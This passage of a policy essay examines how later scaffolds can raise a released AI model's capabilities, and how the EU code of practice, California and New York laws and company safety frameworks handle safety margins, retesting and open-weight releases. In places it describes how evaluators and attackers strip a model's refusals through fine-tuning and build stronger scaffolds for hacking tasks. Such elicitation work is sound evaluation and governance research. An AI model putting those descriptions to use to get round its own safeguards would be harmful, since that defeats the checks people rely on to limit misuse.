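A score of 50% is harder to classify, but the better reading is that the company must update its report. The new scaffold has closed half of the 20-point gap between the January score and the tier, and the model no longer meets the company's own limit of 45%. The model is still below the tier, and the company could argue that it set the margin aside for this kind of gain. It might still justify keeping the model on the market with a 10-point margin, but it would need to explain why 10 points is enough when it wanted 15 in January.

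If the score is 65%, the model has crossed the tier and the company must reassess the risk. The company can then add the safeguards it linked to that tier. If these do not make the risk acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The 25-point jump would also be evidence that the January margin was too small, although it would not prove the company acted unreasonably.

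The code sets no firm deadline for the reassessment, requiring only that the company finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The company must then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. If a proper evaluation takes the suggested 20 business days, the process could last until July or August, while attackers could use the scaffold from the day it appeared.

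If the company had replaced the model with a more capable one in May, the older model might no longer need six-monthly reports, because these cover only a company's most capable models. The company would still have to monitor the older model and respond to new evidence while offering it. Those duties matter because older models have had the most time to gain capabilities from new scaffolds.

Under the glossary's definition, monitoring ends when a company retires a model from the market. If the company had published the weights and then withdrawn them in June, its duty to monitor the model would have ended while people continued to use their copies. Most of the protection for an open-weight model therefore has to come from the January decision and its margin.

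### How large the margin must be

Signatories must test with the best methods available now and leave a margin for later gains, but the European Commission's code gives no number, formula or period for that margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing that risk.

The six months between reports could serve as the minimum planning period for a hosted model. If scaffolds doubled a model's time horizon every year, a company would need to allow for growth by a factor of 1.4 over that period, compared with 32 for an open-weight model that people might use for five years. The code supports treating the two cases differently, since it lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of systemic risk, but it does not specify how many years a company should plan for.

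Companies also have considerable discretion over the tests themselves. GovAI found that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make biological risk evaluations hard to compare across providers. A 15-point margin on one company's test may be more cautious than a 30-point margin on another's, depending on how hard the tasks are and how well each company elicited its model's capabilities.

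Martino Lena argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet companies do not have to disclose them as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, which must give the AI Office details of their margins and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks. The public may learn much less, because companies need only publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

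The AI Office could therefore develop a standard by comparing the margins in companies' reports with how much the same models improved after release. Until it does, two companies with identical results could choose margins of 5 and 25 points, and it would be unclear from the code's text which had complied.

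## What US state laws and company frameworks require

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law currently specifies which scaffolds a developer must test its models with or how much future scaffold improvement it must allow for. A US developer's duties on scaffold overhang therefore depend mostly on the promises in its own framework.

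### SB 1047 and changes made after training

An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Adding a scaffold would plainly have counted as a "post-training modification", which the bill defined as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving it tools or integrating it into other software.

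Before training such a model, a developer would have had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of these modifications. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model or a "derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack. Derivatives included copies of the model combined with other software, so the ban would have covered agents as well as bare models.

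An early draft of California's SB 1047 came closer to requiring an allowance for future scaffolds. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a "positive safety determination" meant that a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to account for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". This wording could include future modifications, but it did not specify how large the margin should be or what period it should cover. The final bill dropped the definition and required "reasonable care" instead.

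### What SB 53 covers

California's current law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, and how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need new disclosures.

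The list does not mention scaffolds, tools or elicitation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The final text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports but does not require it. A company that tested its models in one simple scaffold and described this accurately could probably comply.

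The law's definitions are broader than its testing rules. "Deploying" a model means making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded only if the model did not materially contribute to it. A company that ignored foreseeable scaffolds would therefore leave out part of the risk its framework is supposed to manage.

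Scaffolds do not count toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations because writing one involves no training. The total does include any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. Suppose a company's largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a scaffold gives it a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task. On that task, it would match a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the law would not apply to its developer. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

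### When a California developer must reassess a model

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law does not define "substantially modified", so a company that gives its hosted model much better tools can use its own criteria to decide whether it must publish a new report. If an outsider publishes the tools, the company does not have to publish a new report, because it has not deployed anything.

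The hypothetical company in the discussion of the EU code released a model in January that scored 40% on a hacking test. In June, an outside scaffold raised the score to 65%, above the company's 60% threshold. The EU code would require a new risk assessment, but SB 53's transparency rules would not. The law requires a yearly review of the framework, but that review covers the company's procedures and need not include retesting each model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, by default every three months, but only for risks from their internal use of models.

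A large developer must also comply with its own framework. A company that promised to retest its models whenever a much better public scaffold appeared would break the law by failing to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but notes that it is unclear what counts as one. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since specific ones are easier to break.

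The second provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The company's January statement that the model was below the threshold would be protected. If the company repeated it in August, after its own retest had produced the 65% score, it would probably lose this protection.

### New York's two versions

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Unlike the first version, the replacement does not deal with scaffolds.

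The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, required developers to describe in detail how they tested whether someone could run a model with "increased computational resources" or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. These two conditions correspond to larger token budgets and new scaffolds. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), developers also had to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Such records would have had to identify the scaffold, since nobody can reproduce an agent's score without it.

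The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed these provisions before they had any practical effect. The new text, published in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, with the same yearly framework review and the same undefined category of "substantially modified" models. It is slightly more demanding in places. For example, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and the company must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days.

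New York's law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could presumably require companies to disclose the scaffolds and token budgets they used in tests without new legislation. Its power to require a particular scaffold is less certain, because its rules must implement the existing law. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

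### Which scaffolds and attackers the companies assume

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses scaffolds most directly. The April 2025 version calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds currently available. The aim is to approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get from the model. This commits OpenAI to closing the elicitation gap, but it does not require tests with scaffolds that do not yet exist.

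The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. The company says it seeks to give a model "appropriate" scaffolding, so that its tests cover the systems people will probably build with it. This wording is more forward-looking than OpenAI's, because people may build those systems after the test. But "appropriate" sets no minimum standard, so an evaluator could satisfy it with an ordinary scaffold.

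In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, but the thresholds do describe who might use the model. One concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns novel weapons and assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Such a team could build its own scaffold, so a test using only public scaffolds would probably be too weak for the second threshold.

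Anthropic's threshold for automated research also includes a cost limit. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5. If an agent could do this work at 20 times the cost of the staff, the model would not meet the threshold. If running costs then fell to a quarter, the model would meet it with the same weights and scaffold.

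The threshold can also be met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Better scaffolds could contribute to the speedup, and this condition would capture their effect even if Anthropic's tests had missed it, but only once the capability was already in use.

### How the frameworks allow for later gains

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. OpenAI promises to account for this uncertainty but does not state a margin.

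Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the formula for a safety margin. Its February 2025 framework describes "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. A model that scores at the alert threshold might reach a critical capability level (the company's term for a capability threshold) before the next round of tests. The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical capability level. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold.

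With a critical level of 40 hours and tests every six months, the alert threshold would have to be about 28 hours or lower if scaffolds doubled a model's time horizon every year, or 20 hours or lower if they quadrupled it. Further training between tests would require a larger buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google DeepMind's framework does not give a growth rate, so outsiders cannot check whether a buffer is large enough. A buffer that lasts only until the next test gives little protection for an open-weight model.

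Anthropic's earlier policies addressed gains that accumulate over time more explicitly. The first version, from September 2023, required new tests every three months to track improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Later versions changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements and required staff to forecast informally how much further elicitation might raise the results before the next round. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, which implies a margin of unspecified size.

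Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards against that harm.

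This flexibility is defensible, since a test specified in 2023 could be nearly useless for a 2026 agent. But outsiders have a harder time telling whether a company has allowed enough for later scaffolds, because they cannot compare its decision with a rule it set beforehand.

Google DeepMind also removed a fixed schedule. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version says only that the company intends to test its most powerful models regularly.

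### What leads to a retest

Microsoft has made one of the clearest commitments to retest a model whose weights have not changed. According to Stelling and colleagues, it promises to retest its models at least twice a year to see how far fine-tuning and new tools have improved them. A better public scaffold should affect the next scheduled test but would not trigger an immediate one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have left more to their own judgment. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Google DeepMind says it may change its safety cases and safeguards if monitoring after release makes this necessary. Either company could respond to a new scaffold within days, or decide that no response is needed.

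A company could write more specific triggers and still satisfy SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws on the EU code and the California law. It calls for light, possibly automated tests after each doubling of effective compute, after each round of post-training and before the developer gives a model new tools. It also calls for a full assessment after any material change in the model's capabilities or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risk. A scaffold built by an outsider could therefore trigger a full assessment, although the light tests mainly follow the developer's own actions. METR does not endorse the template as an ideal framework.

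METR's template also includes a hacking threshold, which a model reaches when, with proper elicitation, it can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation and a safety margin, so a developer could not just report a low score obtained with a weak scaffold.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely does, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

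One criterion is how a company accounts for scaffolds, fine-tuning and other post-training enhancements in its capability assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic received credit for considering widely accessible enhancements when it determines what a model can do, and Microsoft for retesting every six months. Considering enhancements that are already accessible reduces the elicitation gap, while retesting can detect scaffold overhang as it appears.

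Companies did better on a related criterion, whether their elicitation matches what realistic attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several methods in expert detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, losing points for giving no quantitative details, and five companies scored zero. OpenAI's framework was much weaker on accounting for later gains from post-training enhancements. It must have scored below 50% on that criterion, since only Anthropic and Microsoft reached that level.

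Anthropic scored 100% on testing frequency because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computation. South Korea's Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

The grades measure only whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well with a badly designed process or one it does not follow. The graders also relied on judgment to choose between scores such as 25% and 50%. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later, so its 100% for testing frequency does not apply to the current policy.

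Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

### What companies reported about their tests

A developer can meet the reporting duties in both states with a system card, the document many companies publish alongside a new model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for models released in 2025.

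Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one set of hacking tests in which agents had a code editor and a command line, and the scaffold could reset the agent and automatically summarize its history. For biology, Anthropic analyzed failures to improve its prompts, tested a version of the model trained only to be helpful, and reported success within five attempts on some virology questions.

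OpenAI reported GPT-5's success within 12 attempts on hacking contests. It said it used scaffolds, custom training and special prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which tests used which methods, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score on a particular test came from an agent with a strong or weak scaffold.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro described scaffolds with step-by-step reasoning and reflection, and 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks. For machine learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so the comparison shows whether an agent does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones. An evaluator who tried only one of these splits could underestimate the model even with the same total time.

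The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Their developers may have used such methods without reporting them. But Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models, and outsiders have no published baseline for judging how much later scaffolds add to them.

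## Whether regulators should assume scaffolds that do not exist yet

Regulators most need to assume future scaffolds when nobody can undo a model's release, as when its weights are public. Any allowance for better scaffolds then has to be part of the release decision. If a company can still restrict its model, retesting it as new scaffolds appear can replace most of the guesswork about them.

### Four ways to judge one model

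Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on a new model. With its ordinary scaffold and safeguards, the product can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled human one hour. Testers who remove the model's refusals and try every scaffold they can find raise this time horizon to three hours. The threshold is eight hours, and nobody knows what scaffolds will achieve with the same weights in two years.

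The regulator could judge the model as shipped, at one hour. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this for hosted models, which they say developers can assess as they intend them to run, with instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. Some of these researchers work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and the others at Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Testing the model as shipped covers a product that exists, so an inspector can repeat the test, and the company gets credit for safeguards that work. The test has to include the product's scaffold, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that safety scores from direct calls to a model do not carry over to scaffolded products.

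But many companies also let customers connect their own software to a hosted model, and those customers choose the scaffold. Users of open-weight models can also remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who worked at OpenAI, tested the effects of this on the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The released version scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology skills, it scored above human experts.

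The regulator could instead use the three-hour result, which testers got with the best methods available. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, and both the EU code and OpenAI's own framework call for it. For open-weight models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that developers should test "a reasonable range" of the changes an attacker could feasibly make. Testers have observed the three-hour result, and the developer can dispute it by rerunning the test. It also approximates what attackers could do today, but it may be out of date a year later.

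Regulators can allow for future scaffolds by adding a safety margin when they assess a model's capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists capability gains after release among the main risks of open-weight models, and Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer because later enhancements may raise a model's score. The best argument for a margin is that regulators can't avoid making a forecast, since a regulator who sets no margin is assuming that scaffolds will add nothing. GPT-4's later scores on bug fixing show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

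The last option is to keep the margin small and retest the model after release. Google DeepMind's framework takes this approach, with a buffer meant to last until the next test. A retest uses scaffolds that people have already built, so the regulator does not need to predict how fast they will improve. Retesting also avoids holding back a model because of gains that never happen, as could easily have happened to the model in the 35-release study of Qwen Code. Davidson and colleagues combine several of these options. They want developers to test models with the best enhancements and add a buffer, but say that developers who monitor a model and respond to changes may need less of both.

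### Putting a limit on the imagined scaffold

If regulators may assume any future scaffold, they can fail any model, because there is no limit to how capable an imagined scaffold can be and the developer cannot prove the assumption wrong. A workable rule has to state how far into the future regulators should consider scaffolds and which attacker they should assume.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes, each with several levels: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. On technical skill, an "advanced" attacker can build new workflows around a model, an "expert" can alter its weights, and a "pioneer" makes breakthroughs that extend what anyone can do. Budgets range from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker's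 profile before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that a company could not choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

A regulator could, for example, specify a group of up to twelve people with $1 million and six months, who can build their own scaffolds but cannot retrain a model. Evaluators could then estimate what such a group might achieve. If the regulator instead specified a pioneer who invents new kinds of scaffold, evaluators would again have to predict what a breakthrough will make possible, which nobody can do.

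Past attacks give some guidance on which profile to choose. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin program. A regulator worried about mass casualties may care more about that one case than the forty cheaper ones.

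A profile limits what attackers can build themselves, but someone with $1,000 and a free evening can still download and run a scaffold that a large team published the day before. Tse and colleagues make the same point about safeguards, which a professional team can strip from a model before publishing the altered version. The rule therefore needs a time period as well as a profile. With a two-year period, evaluators would estimate how good public scaffolds will be in two years and what the specified attacker could add to them. They would still have to guess how fast scaffolds will improve, but a developer could see the assumed rate and dispute it.

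### Counting the same caution twice

A safety margin for future scaffolds may duplicate caution already in the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests placing thresholds well below human expert level, for instance halfway, especially for models whose developers intend to publish the weights. It also recommends leaving room for AI models to become cheaper and easier to use.

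Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours. The regulator expects scaffolds to double a model's horizon, so it sets the threshold at 8 hours. If developers then apply their own twofold margin for scaffolds, they can release only models with horizons below 4 hours. The combined margin allows for a fourfold gain, although the regulator and the developers expected only a twofold one.

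The overlap disappears if each allowance covers a different uncertainty. The threshold could be set low because nobody knows exactly how much capability a catastrophe requires, while the margin covers capability gains after the test. Developers would have to state what their margins cover, which they often do not. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed one company's "safety buffer", they could say only that it "likely" referred to later gains from scaffolds and similar enhancements.

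For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights. They also say that such a model should cross a threshold at a lower "as-released" capability than a hosted one. A developer who applied the lower threshold to a score that already included an attacker's fine-tuning would partly count the same modification twice.

### What a small developer can afford

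Heavy elicitation could be too expensive for a small company. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) discuss how EU law limits such burdens through the principle of proportionality, which requires that the burden of a test not clearly outweigh its benefit. They would judge that burden relative to the company's size and capacity, and also consider how it releases the model. Several of them work for the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

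They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. In their hacking example, the cheapest test is HonestCyberEval, which gives the model the code containing a planted flaw and lets it retry in a simple loop. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If a model succeeds, the regulator could ask for BountyBench, which is closer to real security work, or CyberGym, which has more varied flaws and costs the most to run.

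Scaffold overhang makes it important to know why a test is cheap. A model's failure on HonestCyberEval is reassuring because the task is easy. Mougan and colleagues also mention fixed prompts and multiple-choice questions as cheap first tests, but these can be cheap because the model has no tools and no chance to correct itself. Meta's exploitation test had those limits, and GPT-4 Turbo did far better once Naptime removed them. A small developer's first test should therefore use easy tasks and a competent scaffold, which is affordable because public scaffolds exist.

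Small companies would still have to run expensive tests in some cases. A small company that publishes the weights of a highly capable model creates the same risk as a large one, and it cannot correct a mistake later. If it can't afford the tests, it could host the model while someone else tests it. California's law already exempts small developers from its main duties.

### Whether testing creates the better scaffold

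An evaluator who misses the best scaffold underestimates the risk, but publishing that scaffold also gives it to attackers. Attackers already use Artex, a scaffold made for defenders. Techniques that work on an old model often work on newer ones too, so a published scaffold can increase the risk from models other than the one tested.

The risk of publishing a scaffold depends on the field. In programming, companies already spend far more on scaffolds than evaluators do, so publishing one more probably changes little. Far fewer people work on scaffolds for biological weapons research, and a published method could be new to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues described their training methods only in outline and kept the altered weights private. They judged that the benefits of describing the process outweighed the risk of giving attackers ideas.

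Other evaluators could likewise publish the score, the token budget and the general type of scaffold, and share the software only with regulators and approved testers. Researchers without access could not repeat the test, so the public would have to trust those who had it. A margin reduces this problem, because a regulator can allow for a dangerous scaffold without asking anyone to build it.

### When stronger models are already available

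By the time a better scaffold appears, attackers may have better models to use it with. Developers of open-weight models already rely on a version of this argument when they compare a new model with what people can download anyway. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a similar reason for publishing the company's Inkling models in 2026. The models were still comparable to existing open-weight models on dangerous tasks after the company had trained away their refusals.

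The argument is stronger for scaffolds than it may seem, because a new scaffold usually improves rival models too. If a scaffold raises one open-weight model's time horizon from 3 hours to 12 and a rival's from 6 to 20, an attacker will probably use the rival, so publishing the weaker model would have made little difference.

But the rival model has to be available to the same attacker. A hosted model that refuses requests, and whose provider bans accounts, is a poor substitute for weights on the attacker's own computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models from 2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the developer of the best closed model published its weights, other open models might therefore take months to match it. The comparison with rival models is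 least reassuring for the most capable open-weight models, which regulators worry about most.

An open-weight model could also make attacks cheaper, even if it is no more capable than the alternatives. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28, about 45 times less, with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is not enough to justify a release, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

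A fair comparison gives every model the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not its rivals, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those rivals. A company could make the opposite mistake by testing its own model in a weak scaffold and the rivals in strong ones.

Even fair comparisons can allow total risk to grow. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, although each looks acceptable on its own. If ten releases each extend the best open-weight time horizon by 10%, the horizon will end up 2.6 times as long as it was at the start. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed level.

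Defenders can use a better scaffold too, for example to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as preparation time for defenders. If a new scaffold improves an open model only to a level that closed models have already shown, defenders have had some warning, but they get none if the improvement goes beyond that level. This argument about defenders is also weaker in biology, where society cannot respond to a new threat with a software update.

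### What a retest can undo

Redwood Research suggests retesting, which replaces one long forecast with a series of short ones. If a new scaffold brings the model close to the threshold, the company can add safeguards, remove tools or limit access.

This works only while the weights stay on the company's computers. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. A thief can wait for better scaffolds just as the user of an open-weight model can, and the company can't recover the weights by retesting the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 reportedly leaked before Meta published it, and that measures to reduce the risk from open-weight models would probably help with leaked closed models too. A company could therefore prepare an open-weight forecast even for a model it plans to host, and use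 the forecast to decide how well to guard the weights.

Withdrawing a model does not undo an attack. If a company tests every six months, a scaffold that appears at a random moment will be public for three months on average before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart add that better elicitation could suddenly raise both a dangerous ability and the lesser ability that was supposed to give early warning. For these reasons, a hosted model still needs some safety margin, and its developer needs to watch for important scaffolds between tests.

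The company also has to act on the result. Customers may depend on a model by the time a retest goes badly, which gives the company a reason to question the test or delay its response. Such delays are harder to justify if the regulator and the company agree in advance on what action each score requires.

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can delay that irreversible step by releasing the model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines recommends a similar sequence, with evidence from each stage determining whether to proceed, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context. The hosted stage is especially useful for scaffold overhang because the developer can measure how fast scaffolds improve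 the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

The hosted stage has to last long enough to show how much new scaffolds add to a model's capabilities. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model was well below the newest leading models at hacking. Eleven days is long enough for a preliminary test like this one, but far too short to measure the gains from new scaffolds.

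### One test result, three kinds of release

The model from the start of this section has a time horizon of three hours with the best available scaffold, and the threshold is eight hours. The table shows what the model's horizon would be, in hours, at the end of the period a regulator would need to cover, if scaffolds multiply it by 1.2, 2 or 4 each year.

| Release and period covered | Growth of 1.2 | Growth of 2 | Growth of 4 |
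|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, six months until the next test | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Open-weight, one year | 3.6 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Open-weight, two years | 4.3 | 12.0 | 48.0 |

The hosted model stays below the threshold at all three growth rates. Scaffolds would have to multiply its horizon by more than seven a year to push it past eight hours before the next test, so the regulator can approve it without knowing the growth rate precisely. An open-weight release with a two-year period would cross the threshold if scaffolds multiplied its horizon by a factor of more than about 1.6 a year, and nobody currently knows whether the true rate is above that.

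If someone steals the hosted model's weights, the open-weight rows apply to it too. The regulator can't reasonably ban every hosted model that would fail the two-year test just because someone might steal it. But it could require stronger security for a model that passes only because its developer can retest it.

A company need not withdraw a hosted model that later crosses the threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* concludes that if a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests, a company might safely host it with suitable restrictions, but should not give outsiders access to the weights. If a retest of the example model gave nine hours, the company could try to show that its safeguards still worked. The developer of an open-weight model could not rely on refusals, since users can remove them.

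If the developer wants to publish the weights, it could first host the model for six months and then retest it with the best scaffold available. If the retest gives a horizon of 3.2 hours, the model would reach about 4.1 hours after two more years at the same pace, and publishing the weights would look reasonable. If the retest gives 4.2 hours, the same calculation predicts about 16 hours, and the developer should wait.

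A single six-month measurement is still uncertain because few people may have built hacking scaffolds for the model in that time, and more may try once they can also fine-tune it. The developer could partly correct for this by paying a team to improve the scaffold during the hosted stage.

### Who should watch for new scaffolds, and who should pay

The developer of a hosted model is the natural choice for both jobs because it earns money from the model, can restrict it, and can see some new scaffolds in use. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyze what customers send to and receive from a model, and block risky enhancements. Because the developer benefits from a low score, an outside evaluator should repeat at least some of the tests.

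The computing cost of a retest can be small. AISI paid roughly $85 to run Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on a simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. Ten such runs in a new scaffold would cost about $850. The larger expense is skilled labor to adapt the scaffold to the model and read the failed runs.

Open-weight models are harder to monitor because their developers cannot see most of how people use them. Tse and colleagues suggest watching the altered versions that people publish, and looking for misuse of similar hosted models as an indirect sign. Users have published thousands of models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for infrastructure that can evaluate them at scale. A public institute could run just the few most capable models in each important scaffold, on the same tasks, since nobody needs to test them all in every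 new one.

These tests could not recall weights that have already been released, but they would give defenders warning and show whether the margins at release had been large enough. They would also provide the growth rates that regulators need for the next decision. It makes sense for public bodies to run the tests, since every developer and defender benefits from the results and no single company has much reason to pay for the testing.

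Part of the money could still come from developers. When a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, a regulator could charge a fee large enough to cover retests for the period on which the margin is based. The fee could depend on revenue, so that it does not keep small developers from publishing.

Britain's AISI already tracks leading open-weight models, but it made no special effort to improve their performance for its 2026 comparison with closed models. AISI says this probably led it to underestimate the open-weight models slightly. To detect scaffold overhang, an institute would have to make that effort and repeat it on the same weights long after attention had moved to newer models.
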